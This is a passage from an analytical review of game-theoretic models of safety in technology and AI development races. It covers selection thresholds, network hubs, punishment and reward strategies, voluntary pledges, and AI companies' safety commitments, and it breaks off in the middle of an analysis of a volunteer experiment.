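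The collective threshold stays at 0.33 only because a setback ruins just the team that caused it. If any UNSAFE team's disaster ruins every team, as in the earlier variant with two developers, then N teams that all play UNSAFE survive with probability (1 − p_r)^N. For five teams, the collective threshold falls to 0.08 and the selection threshold to 0.88, so the dilemma zone between them covers most levels of risk.

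### More rivals in a long race

In a long race the teams live on market income, and the effect of N depends on what happens to the market. *To Regulate or Not* keeps b fixed. Each new team then takes a slice of the same income but pays the full cost of its own precautions, and the collective threshold becomes

p_r > 1 − (b − Nc) / (b(1 − p_fo)).

With no detection, this is Nc/b. In the worked example it rises from 0.50 with two teams to 0.75 with three. With four teams, precautions use up each team's whole income, so SAFE is never collectively better.

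The CS threshold is the collective threshold divided by the number of teams, N. With no detection, it equals c/b, or 0.25, for any N. The collective threshold rises from 0.50 with two teams to 0.75 with three, so the reversed dilemma between CS and AU widens from risks of 0.25–0.50 to risks of 0.25–0.75.

If each new team brought its own customers, so that b grew in proportion to N, the collective threshold would stay at 0.50. The low CS threshold also depends on exempting CS from the setback risk. Without that exemption, the reversed dilemma disappears for any N, as it did with two teams. These results therefore don't show that crowded industries need more encouragement to take risks.

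The formula is also unreliable when detection is likely, because it assumes that UNSAFE teams are always caught together. For two teams and a detection probability of 0.5, it gives a collective threshold of 0, while the two-team model gives 0.33.

### Developers with unequal numbers of rivals

Cimpeanu and colleagues placed developers in a fixed network, where each developer raced against and copied only its neighbours. They used the standard payoffs, the strategies AS and AU, races of W = 100 and W = 1,000,000, and a selection intensity of β = 1.

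They compared three arrangements. In a complete network, each of 100 developers competed with all the others. On a square lattice of 1,024 developers, each had four rivals. In scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, each had about four rivals on average, but most had fewer and a few hubs had very many. Such networks arise when newcomers tend to link to those who already have many links. In one of the two scale-free types, a developer's rivals were often each other's rivals too.

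Placing developers on a lattice changed the results very little, though some developers were SAFE near the upper edge of the short-race dilemma zone, where none had been before. A version with eight neighbours gave much the same result.

Scale-free networks reduced the dilemma in both kinds of race. In the short race, SAFE behaviour spread over a much wider range of risks, though some of the dilemma zone remained. In the long race, more developers were UNSAFE at the risks where that was collectively better, but some were also UNSAFE at risks just beyond that range. Both effects were stronger when a developer's rivals also competed with each other.

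Hubs probably make such a difference because a developer's success in these simulations is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. In short races with a setback risk of 0.6, the payoff matrix gives a SAFE hub with 50 SAFE rivals 51 per race, or 2,550 in total. A rival with four races that turns UNSAFE earns at most 61 per race, or 244 in total, so the hub will not copy that rival, and the rival will probably copy the hub and become SAFE again.

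Only another hub can compete with a hub. An UNSAFE hub does well at first, but its small rivals copy it, and the hub then earns 50 × 30.8, or 1,540. The outcome between hubs therefore tends to depend on whether a SAFE neighbourhood earns more than an UNSAFE one, which is the same comparison that determines the collective threshold.

Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, which they interpret as a cost of maintaining each link. The benefit then almost disappeared. The SAFE hub's payoff is now 51 and its UNSAFE rival's is 61, so shortcuts spread as they do in the baseline model.

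So the result depends on whether firms copy the rival with the highest total profit or the one with the highest profit per project. A manager deciding whether to skip a safety test might well look at profit per project. Summing the payoffs also implies that a hub can run 50 races at full speed and that a disaster in one doesn't affect the other 49. But a dangerous drug can hurt all of a company's products, which would give hubs a further reason to be careful. The claim that unequal industries need less regulation seems plausible, but it depends on summing payoffs rather than averaging them, and nobody has tested that choice on firms.

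### Committed safe players

If small developers copy hubs, a regulator might only need to persuade the hubs to develop safely. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by making some developers always play SAFE, regardless of their payoffs, starting with the best connected.

In the short race at a setback risk of 0.5, which is in the dilemma zone, hubs were already more inclined to be SAFE than other developers. Fixing the hubs as SAFE sharply reduced UNSAFE behaviour among the rest, and the effect levelled off once the best-connected medium-sized developers were also fixed as SAFE. At a risk of 0.1, where UNSAFE work is collectively better, the same policy reduced UNSAFE behaviour only gradually.

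In the long race, players in hubs preferred to be UNSAFE whether or not that was collectively better. But with a detection probability of 0.6, a single player committed to SAFE in the largest hub, just 0.1% of the population, usually turned everyone SAFE. This happened both at a setback risk of 0.3, where SAFE is collectively better, and at 0.1, where it is not.

The payoffs show why one player is enough in a long race but not in a short one. The table gives what a hub with 50 UNSAFE rivals would earn at the detection probabilities used in the simulations.

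| Race | The hub is SAFE | The hub is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with p_r = 0.5 and p_fo = 0.5 | 90 | 1,913 |
| Long, with p_r = 0.1 and p_fo = 0.6 | 102 | 58 |

In the long race, the SAFE hub gains the customers its rivals lose when they are caught, so it earns more than any of them and they copy it. In the short race, the hub loses every prize. Even a small UNSAFE rival with four races would earn about 190, twice as much as the hub, so it would have no reason to copy the hub.

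Committed hubs worked in the short race partly because each simulation began with a random mix of strategies, so a hub had some SAFE rivals from the start. In an industry where every company already cuts corners, one large, careful company would probably have no followers.

The network also matters. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made 10% of the developers permanently SAFE in a population where everyone competes with everyone, the other developers hardly changed their behaviour. The researchers suggest that an effect would require a much lower β. In their review of AI and social physics, Han and colleagues likewise report that the benefit of unconditional cooperators depends on the intensity of selection.

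An equilibrium model of the AI industry also gives limited support to relying on one careful company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose what share of their computing power to use to make their AI more capable. In the main scenario, each uses 50%, and the probability of a catastrophe that ruins all three is 75%. A common rule for all three would cut the share to 0.06% and the probability to 6%. If only one company adopts that share, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, but they show how rivals can cut back in response to one company's restraint and still leave most of the danger in place.

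### Does the faster developer always win?

In the baseline model, whoever has even the slightest lead gets the prize. Much of the research on patent races instead assumes that discovery is partly luck.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) is an early example. Each firm makes one investment, which sets its chance of a discovery in any period, and the first to succeed wins. If five firms each have a 10% chance per year, the first discovery is expected after about two years, and each firm has a one in five chance of making it. If one firm's yearly chance were 15% instead, it would be more likely to win than any other firm, but it could easily lose.

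Adding this kind of luck to the baseline model removes the dilemma zone from the short race. In each round, a SAFE developer has a 1/W chance of finishing and an UNSAFE one has an s/W chance. Per round of racing, the SAFE developer earns B/W from the prize on average, and the UNSAFE one earns (1 − p_r) × sB/W. These averages don't depend on their rivals, because a rival that makes winning less likely also makes the race end sooner. The selection threshold and the collective threshold are therefore both 1 − 1/s for any number of teams.

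If we count the payoff from one race instead of the average per round, a dilemma remains, but over a much smaller range of setback risks. With two developers and s = 1.5, the range is 0 to 0.18, compared with 0 to 0.67 when the faster developer always wins.

The law can also make the race less intense by changing who gets the prize. In a 2010 paper on the winner-take-all principle, Denicolò and Franzoni asked whether the first inventor should get everything or share the prize with a later one. If the runner-up in the baseline model's short race received a quarter of B, the selection threshold would fall from 0.78 to 0.60. With an equal split, it would fall to 0.33, the same as the collective threshold.

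Models of races for dangerous technologies give similar results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that differ in skill and choose once how much safety to give up for better performance. The best performer always wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. In this model, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when there is greater enmity between them and, more surprisingly, when they have information about each other's capabilities.

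In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to this model for two states competing over a military technology. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance gives a large advantage. With their formula, a state that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99% when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, which fits what happens to the dilemma zone when we add luck to the baseline model.

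Their work also shows what the baseline model misses by assuming that rivals are equally capable. A state that learns it is far ahead or far behind has less reason to cut corners, while two states that learn they are close may drop most of their precautions. Public information about capabilities is therefore more dangerous than private information only if the race is highly decisive. *Information Hazards in AI Races* makes the same argument in almost the same words and applies this limit directly to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Stafford and others, in which a wider gap between rivals raised the risk when enmity was high and lowered it when enmity was low.

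None of these models can be used to test whether the length of a race matters. In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each player chooses once, with no rounds and no income along the way, so nothing corresponds to W. Loury's model includes waiting time, but the firms' investments determine it, and the firms earn nothing before the discovery.

### When a disaster hits every developer

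The baseline model predicts that developers will choose SAFE if shortcuts are dangerous enough. That prediction is less certain when a disaster caused by one developer also harms its careful rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the danger rises. This agrees with the N-team version of the baseline model, although the firms here calculate their best response instead of copying others.

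They also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a firm staying out of the race would suffer from a catastrophe just the same, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

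Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety reverses at the same point. More resources make AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. The baseline model cannot produce this result because its developers have no budget to divide.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AGI race in which a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions where developers rush to deploy at an expected loss, rather than deterring them. This directly contradicts the compliance zone, because the two models differ in what happens to the loser. In the baseline model, two SAFE developers face no disaster, and a SAFE developer that loses to an UNSAFE one merely earns little. In the AGI model, a developer that holds back may still face ruin from its rival's technology, so a higher risk makes holding back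 less attractive as well as rushing.

The right description depends on the technology. A firm that tests its heart drug properly will not be ruined because a competitor's heart drug turns out to be toxic, but a laboratory that handles viruses carefully is still exposed to a pandemic that starts in a careless laboratory.

Gan's model also has a shared catastrophe, and extra companies again make the race faster. The share of computing power that each company uses for capability research rises from 11% with two companies to 50% with three and to the maximum of 95% with four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures assume that each company contributes a smaller part of the total danger as others join. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan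 calculated, from one company to five.

### Does the length of the race matter in other models?

Two older lines of research do give time a role. In Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 model, the cost of adopting a new technology falls over the years, so a firm would like to wait, but it may adopt early to stop its rival from being first. Harris and Vickers (1987) studied races with several steps, in which the leader tries harder than the follower and both try hardest when they are close together. Both papers support the general idea that position and timing change how firms compete, but neither includes safety. In Harris and Vickers's races, the gap between the rivals has much of the effect that the length of the race has in the baseline model.

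In *Strategic Preemption*, rivals' checks on each other's research slow the race during development but make it less stable near the end, when one side might break away. This difference between stages resembles the difference between a distant and a near prize.

Gan tested the length of the race more directly. The race in this model runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months in the main scenario. When Gan doubled it to 36 months, the conflict remained. A common rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 71 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario.

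This test could not show the companies slowing down, because Gan also readjusted how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, so that they would still choose to spend 50% on capability research. It therefore doesn't count against the baseline model, in which more time can bring private and collective interests together. When Gan left that setting alone and shortened the period to less than about 13 months, the companies raced faster, as we would expect from the baseline model.

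Gan's companies also gain nothing from serving customers during the race, so market income cannot replace the prize as the main incentive, as it does in the baseline model. A longer race only delays the same prize. Gan's result and the baseline model's may both be right, for different industries.

Among equilibrium models, the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the closest to a long race. Two firms continuously earn profits that depend on how advanced their technology is, and there is no final prize. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

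The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a disaster rate. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Starting level with each other and with safety, the firms have three possibilities:

- If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is not an equilibrium, and both firms earn more by racing.
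- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms would earn more by pacing.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms may get stuck in the worse of two equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Unlike the short race, this model has no range that resembles a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the only equilibrium although both firms would prefer restraint.

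Retaliation helps to explain the difference. In the middle range, two firms can keep to a safe pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat works because most of their profits still lie ahead. CS relies on a similar threat in the baseline model, where it fails if the prize is near and works if market income matters more. Fudenberg and Koh's model therefore supports the part of the argument about long races, but its firms look ahead instead of copying, and a disaster hits both.

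They also give some support to the claim that developers in long races can be too careful. Under certain conditions, including a constant disaster rate and profits that grow quickly with a firm's own progress, both firms could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing themselves forever. This requires that each firm can rely on the other to give it a turn.

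## Which incentives make developers safer without stopping useful risk-taking?

In a short race, a careful developer gains little by copying an UNSAFE rival, because the rival keeps its half-step lead and wins. The careful developer could instead try to slow the rival down or help other careful developers go faster. Han and colleagues added both options to the baseline model. They later proposed a third, in which developers choose whether to pledge to work safely and risk punishment only if they break the pledge.

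### Slowing down unsafe rivals

A developer using the punishing strategy, PS, plays SAFE in every round. If its rival plays UNSAFE, the developer reduces the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α from the next round on. These reductions do not grow if the rival plays UNSAFE again. Real firms might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share knowledge with it.

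Suppose that both developers lose the same amount of speed and that it is less than s. An AU developer completes s steps in the first round and s − s_α in each later one, so the race lasts

r = (W − s_α) / (s − s_α)

rounds. The AU developer still finishes first and takes the whole prize, but its average per round falls from sB/W to B/r. A PS developer gets half the prize against another PS developer and nothing against AU. Leaving out the one-round payoffs, PS is risk-dominant over AU if

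B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × (B/r + sB/(2W)).

Multiplying both sides by 2W/B gives 1 > (1 − p_r) × (s + 2W/r), and so the selection threshold for PS:

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

The inequality is the one in the paper, but some electronic copies lose a fraction bar and show 2Wr instead of 2W/r, which would put the threshold close to 1. The paper also states that the condition is easier to meet when r is smaller, but the formula implies that it is harder. The paper's advice to slow the rival as much as possible is consistent with the formula.

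With W = 100 and s = 1.5, the thresholds are:

| Speed that each developer loses | Rounds until AU finishes (r) | PS spreads above p_r = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 or more | Never | 0.33 |

In the last row, both developers stop making progress and neither wins the prize. PS then spreads throughout the dilemma zone, because PS developers still do well against each other.

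Han and colleagues point out that punishment can work here even when it hurts the punisher as much as the offender, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas it has to hurt the offender much more than the punisher. But their result relies on averaging payoffs per round, because a slowed AU developer still collects the same prize, only later. If there is just one prize to win, equal speed cuts smaller than s leave the selection threshold at 2/3, the same as without punishment. Mild punishment would therefore do little in a race for a single patent unless the delay reduced the developer's payoff.

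### When punishment works too well

Punishment becomes much more powerful if it makes the UNSAFE developer lose. The punisher must end up faster than its rival, so s_β must exceed s_α by more than the UNSAFE developer's original speed advantage, s − 1. With s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, values that Han and colleagues use in their later paper on pledges, the PS developer moves at 0.7 steps per round after the first round, and the AU developer at 0.5. The PS developer overtakes its rival and finishes after about 142 rounds.

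At a setback risk of 0.1, which lies in the innovation zone, the payoffs per round are:

| The developer's strategy | Rival is PS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| PS | 51 | 71.5 |
| AU | 1.7 | 69.3 |

PS spreads because it earns more against either rival, even though two AU developers would earn more than two PS developers. In a population of 100 developers with AS, AU and PS and β = 0.1, the published payoffs give AU a long-run share of about 3%, compared with nearly 100% if nobody punishes. Punishment lowers the average payoff from 69.3 to about 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. The incentive that would solve the problem in the dilemma zone also suppresses risk-taking that benefits the developers.

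It is a loss for everyone only if the public harm from a setback is less than about 1.2 times the prize, the break-even point calculated earlier for this level of risk.

Punishers also have trouble sustaining themselves. As with CS in a long race, chance can turn a PS population into an AS one, which AU can invade. PS can then replace AU, and the cycle starts again.

In the model, only careful developers can punish, and only for UNSAFE work. Han and his co-authors acknowledge that a firm may slow a competitor for worse reasons, for example through cyber-attacks. If an UNSAFE firm could also punish, it could slow a SAFE one and extend its own lead.

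### Rewarding safe rivals

A developer with the rewarding strategy, RS, is also SAFE in every round, but it helps a SAFE rival instead of punishing an UNSAFE one. It gives up s_α of its own speed to raise the rival's by s_β. The help might be knowledge, staff or other support.

Two RS developers help each other and both move at a speed of 1 + s_β − s_α. Against AU, an RS developer gives no help and loses the prize, just as AS does. RS is therefore risk-dominant over AU if

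(1 + s_β − s_α) × B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W),

which gives the threshold

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

Rewards lower the threshold only if the help speeds up the receiver more than it slows down the giver. This is plausible for a testing tool that a firm has already built and can copy for a rival, but less so for engineers on loan, whom the lender has to do without. If the help adds 0.7 to the rival's speed and takes 0.2 from the giver's, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.67. Han and colleagues also consider a much larger reward, which takes 1.5 from the giver's speed (s_α) and adds 3 to the rival's (s_β). The threshold is then 0.44.

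In the example with the larger reward, at a setback risk of 0.75, the payoffs are:

| The developer's strategy | Rival is AS | Rival is AU | Rival is RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 51 | 0.6 | 401 |
| AU | 38.1 | 19.3 | 38.1 |
| RS | 1 | 0.6 | 126 |

Two rewarders earn 126 each, more than any other pair with the same strategy. But an AS developer facing a rewarder gets help without giving any, so it moves at four times its normal speed and wins the whole prize. Rewarders therefore lose out to AS almost as soon as they become common.

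Rewarders (RS) are still useful while they last, because AS seldom replaces AU directly. RS replaces AU more easily, since a few rewarders that meet each other earn far more than AU developers, and AS then replaces RS. With 100 developers and β = 0.01, a population of only AS and AU is UNSAFE about 96% of the time at this risk. Adding RS cuts the UNSAFE share to about 20% and raises AS to 79%, although RS makes up only 0.2% of the population.

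Punishment with the same two numbers would leave UNSAFE at about 31%. The paper likewise finds that rewards work better than punishment in this example, although punishment works at least as well in most of its other examples.

Rewards have little effect in the innovation zone, for the same reason that rewarders stay rare. If RS replaces AU there, AS soon replaces RS, and when the risk is low, AU soon replaces AS. The population returns to UNSAFE development, which the modellers regard as the desired outcome, but it is desirable only compared with AS. At a setback risk of 0.1, two AU developers earn 69.3 each, while two rewarders in this example would earn 126 without any risk.

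It is also hard to imagine one competitor giving another so large a reward. A rewarder that faces AS would give up 1.5 of speed when it has only 1, so it would have to undo its own work to help. A government or charity could pay for safe work without having to survive in the race, but Han and colleagues studied only rewards between rivals. When they put punishers and rewarders in the same population, the punishers prevailed, because a PS developer accepts rewards without giving any.

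They favour strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. When the risk is unknown, they consider rewards the safer choice because rewards cannot cause over-regulation.

### Punishing only broken promises

To punish UNSAFE work only where it is harmful, a regulator would have to know both the risk and the speed advantage in advance. In their paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues try to avoid this problem by letting developers sort themselves.

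Before a race starts, each developer says whether it is willing to pledge to be SAFE. An agreement exists only if both are. Anyone who then breaks it faces a loss of speed, while a developer that never signed may be UNSAFE without punishment. There are five strategies:

- AS-in developers are willing to pledge. They are SAFE if there is an agreement and UNSAFE if there is not, and they never punish.
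- AS-out developers refuse to pledge but are always SAFE.
- AU-in developers pledge and then break their promise.
- AU-out developers refuse to pledge and are openly UNSAFE.
- PS developers behave like AS-in, but also punish a rival that breaks an agreement with them.

With s = 1.5, AU-out prevailed in the innovation zone. PS prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone, while AS-out prevailed in the upper part and in the compliance zone. UNSAFE work was therefore common where it gave developers the higher payoff and much rarer elsewhere. Results were similar for β = 0.1, 1 and 10.

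The payoffs explain why nobody needs to know the risk beforehand. Let x stand again for B/(2W). Two PS developers sign an agreement, work safely and earn x each, apart from the small cost of making the agreement. When PS meets AU-out, there is no agreement, so both are UNSAFE from the first round and tie. Each then earns (1 − p_r) × sx, which is also what two AU-out developers earn. PS is risk-dominant over AU-out if

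x + (1 − p_r) × sx > 2 × (1 − p_r) × sx,

which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

That is the collective threshold. Whichever of these two strategies spreads is also the one that gives developers the higher average payoff.

A CS player learns that its rival is UNSAFE only after the first round, when it is too late to win. If the rival refuses to pledge, a PS player learns this before the race begins.

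Pledges can also help an industry that is already UNSAFE become safe. At a setback risk of 0.9, with β = 0.1 and no detection, a lone AS developer takes over an AU population with a probability of about 0.015%. A lone PS developer among AU-out developers ties every race and earns as much as they do. Once there is a second PS developer, the two can sign an agreement and each earn 51 when they race each other, instead of 7.7. Without the cost of agreements, the lone PS developer takes over with a probability of about 14%.

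### Who should do the punishing?

In the peer version, the developer that kept its pledge punishes the one that broke it. With cuts of s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, the offender loses the race. If both cuts are 1, the offender still wins, after 198 rounds, and some developers pledge in order to cheat.

AS-in developers create a further weakness. They benefit from agreements but leave punishment to others, and they earn as much as PS developers when nobody cheats. AS-in can therefore become common by chance, and AU-in developers can then exploit it.

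An institution outside the race, such as the European Union, could punish developers instead. Because the punisher is not a competitor, this version of the model has no PS strategy and no s_α. Han and colleagues found a pattern similar to that of peer punishment. With an institutional cut of 1, sanctioning all UNSAFE work caused over-regulation at low risks, but sanctioning only broken pledges avoided it. With a cut of 0.5, over-regulation was less severe, but the sanctions were also less effective in the dilemma zone.

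A vaccine developer can collect its prize only after showing an authority that it followed the safety procedures. The authority can withhold the prize from a developer that hasn't done so, and doesn't need to slow anyone down. Many software firms, by contrast, can release a product without approval.

### What pledges require

Punishment has to come early, and in the model it does, because each developer sees what its rival did in the previous round. If a breach stayed hidden, the offender would gain half a step each round. A peer punishing with s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1 would then close the gap by only 0.2 steps per round. In a race of 100 steps, it would have to discover the breach within about 36 rounds to win, and skipped tests can easily stay secret for a third of a project. If an institution imposed the same cut, the safe developer would keep its full speed and could still win if the breach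 were discovered by about round 50.

Developers also need to learn the risk eventually, even if no regulator knows it in advance. PS spreads in the dilemma zone because UNSAFE developers have setbacks and others see that they earn less. Learning from setbacks can work for faults that ruin a product every few years, but it is unreliable for rare disasters because an industry may go through many successful races before the first disaster.

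The sorting follows the developers' interests, not the public's. If a setback does the public harm worth 3.3 times the prize, safe development is better overall at any risk above about 0.04. But AU-out still spreads at risks up to 0.33, and the pledge system protects developers who choose it. In a short policy summary, Han and colleagues argue that companies should be able to opt out without repercussions. That rule is reasonable if accidents mainly hurt the company that causes them, but it is dangerous if they hurt patients or passengers.

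The analysis covers only short races between two developers. In a long race, comparing PS with AU-out again gives the collective threshold, because both developers earn π_SS under an agreement and (1 − p_r) × π_UU without one. But pledges would add less in a long race, because a conditional strategy that bears its own risk can already achieve the same result.

Having more rivals would be a bigger obstacle to agreement. If every team must sign and half of all developers are willing to, a willing developer in a five-team race has only a one in sixteen chance that all its rivals will sign too. A partial agreement would be easier to reach, but its members would lose the prize to any team that stayed out. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more players, but leave that analysis to future work.

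### Users, regulators and the media

Customers can also punish developers. Evolutionary models from 2025 and 2026 add users who decide whether to adopt a technology, and some include regulators or journalists whose behaviour evolves.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models populations of developers, users, regulators, and commentators such as journalists and other opinion leaders. If commentators investigate developers and always report accurately, users adopt only safe products. With the paper's parameter values, a safe developer then earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing, so developers become safe without help from regulators.

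If commentators investigate regulators instead, users adopt products only where regulation is effective. A safe developer still earns 3.5, but an unsafe one pays a fine and earns 2.5. Trust and safe development are stable under a wide range of conditions, but can fail when regulation is very expensive and even unsafe products have some value to users.

Commentators have interests of their own, and careful reporting is costly. Under the paper's equations, investigating pays if

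share of users who follow recommendations × chance that an uninformed report is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating.

With a reward of 1, a penalty of 1, a cost of 0.5 and a 50% chance of error, journalists benefit from investigating only if more than half of all users follow their recommendations. They therefore have little reason to investigate an industry whose customers ignore them.

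Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, leave out regulators. Users can pay for a good news source, which is right 90% of the time in the main example, or use a free one that gives random advice. A developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product. Safe development and adoption persisted when safety cost the developer less than about 0.25 and good information cost the user less than about 0.35.

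Even then, the population did not settle. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying for information and adopted everything, which made unsafe products profitable again. As these spread, users returned to the good source, and the cycle restarted. But of nearly 1.2 million initial mixtures of strategies, 38.6% ended with only unsafe products and no users. In a finite population where players sometimes tried a random strategy, the industry could escape that state.

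*Trust or Check?* (2026) also focuses on the cost of checking. It models repeated dealings between users and developers and treats trust as a decision to monitor less. It concludes that cheaper monitoring helps users judge how far to trust a developer and gives developers a reason to be trustworthy. Without cheaper monitoring, developers can shift more and more of the risk onto users.

These results are compatible with the finding that detection hardly matters in a short race, because an exposed developer in the baseline model can still win the prize. In the models with users, an exposed developer loses the customer, and these models include no prize, speed advantage or rival. Media scrutiny should therefore work best in long races and in short ones where the prize consists of sales to informed buyers. It would do little in a race for a patent or a military contract. It also does little to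 protect outsiders, since users in these models refuse only products that would harm themselves. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge this limit and list biased decisions against minorities among the harms they leave out.

### Have AI developers kept their pledges?

AI companies have made voluntary safety promises since 2023. Most of these promises bind a single company, whether or not its rivals sign, and carry no fixed penalty, so their record gives some idea of what happens when a pledge lacks the features that the model requires.

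*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score how well leading companies had kept commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored at least 60%. Much of the commitments' wording was vague, and nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance, so a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a broken promise. This uncertainty is a serious defect in a system that relies on punishing breaches.

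According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, gave no company more than a C+ in its latest AI Safety Index. Its evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an article in a newsletter critical of the company, reports that Anthropic dropped a 2023 commitment to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026, the company replaced it with published goals against which it grades itself. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that pausing alone would not make the world safer while others continued.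 The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), published on an anonymous website, reports that one company's framework allows it to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

The model would lead us to expect such conditions. PS and AS-in developers keep to safe work only if their rival has signed too, and a developer that is SAFE whatever its rival does loses every short race against an UNSAFE one. This suggests that a promise which ignores what rivals do will be hard to keep in a close race. It does not mean that either company now works without precautions, since both companies' frameworks still provide for safety tests.

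There is also evidence of restraint. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after cybersecurity researchers rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" under the company's own framework. OpenAI kept to the framework even though the pause cut off some business customers in the middle of their work. However, one short pause cannot show what a company would do if stopping meant losing the race.

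A newer promise, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, comes closer to a joint agreement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team oversee the controls, bring in outside assessors and report to an independent board committee. The outside assessors could make breaches easier to see, but the accord sets no penalty for a breach. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, but it has no legal force.

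The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but competition law, which the model leaves out, restricts agreements between rivals. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord may help to protect such cooperation. Without that protection, developers could face legal penalties for making a pledge as well as for breaking one.

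An industry body could play the role of the institution in the model. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, using as an example the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokers in the United States and can fine or expel them. If membership were voluntary and only members faced sanctions, the body would resemble the institutional version of the pledge. If every developer had to pass the tests, it would be closer to a sanction on all UNSAFE work, which would protect the public more but carry a greater risk of over-regulation.

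## Do people and language models behave as the model predicts?

The baseline model assumes that developers copy whoever earns more, and predicts that in a short race they will ignore safety unless shortcuts are very dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han ran a short race with paid volunteers, who took many shortcuts at every level of danger. Other experiments give some support to the copying assumption. None of them tests the model's main claim, that the length of the race decides which behaviour spreads.

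### A short race for volunteers

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays study participants, and 340 of them finished. Each played one race against one other person. The researchers instructed them to act for a company in a technological race and to choose SAFE or UNSAFE in every round.

A SAFE move took a player one step forward and an UNSAFE move one and a half. Each round's payoffs were those of the worked example, from 0.6 for a SAFE player with an UNSAFE rival to 2.4 for that rival. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players shared the prize.

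A setback could then wipe out the winner's earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner chose UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who chose UNSAFE in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing those earnings. After every round, both players could see each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress.

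The prize was worth 100/9, or about 11, per round, nearly three times the market income of 4. That made it a short race, though a much milder one than the worked example.

Both players stopped at the same random moment, so, unlike in the baseline model, speed helped decide who won but did not shorten the race. That is why the collective threshold was only about 0.13.

We can find the selection threshold from the total payoffs. An AS player expects 59 against AS and 5.4 against AU. Before the setback risk, an AU player expects 121.6 against AS and 68 against AU. AS is therefore risk-dominant over AU if

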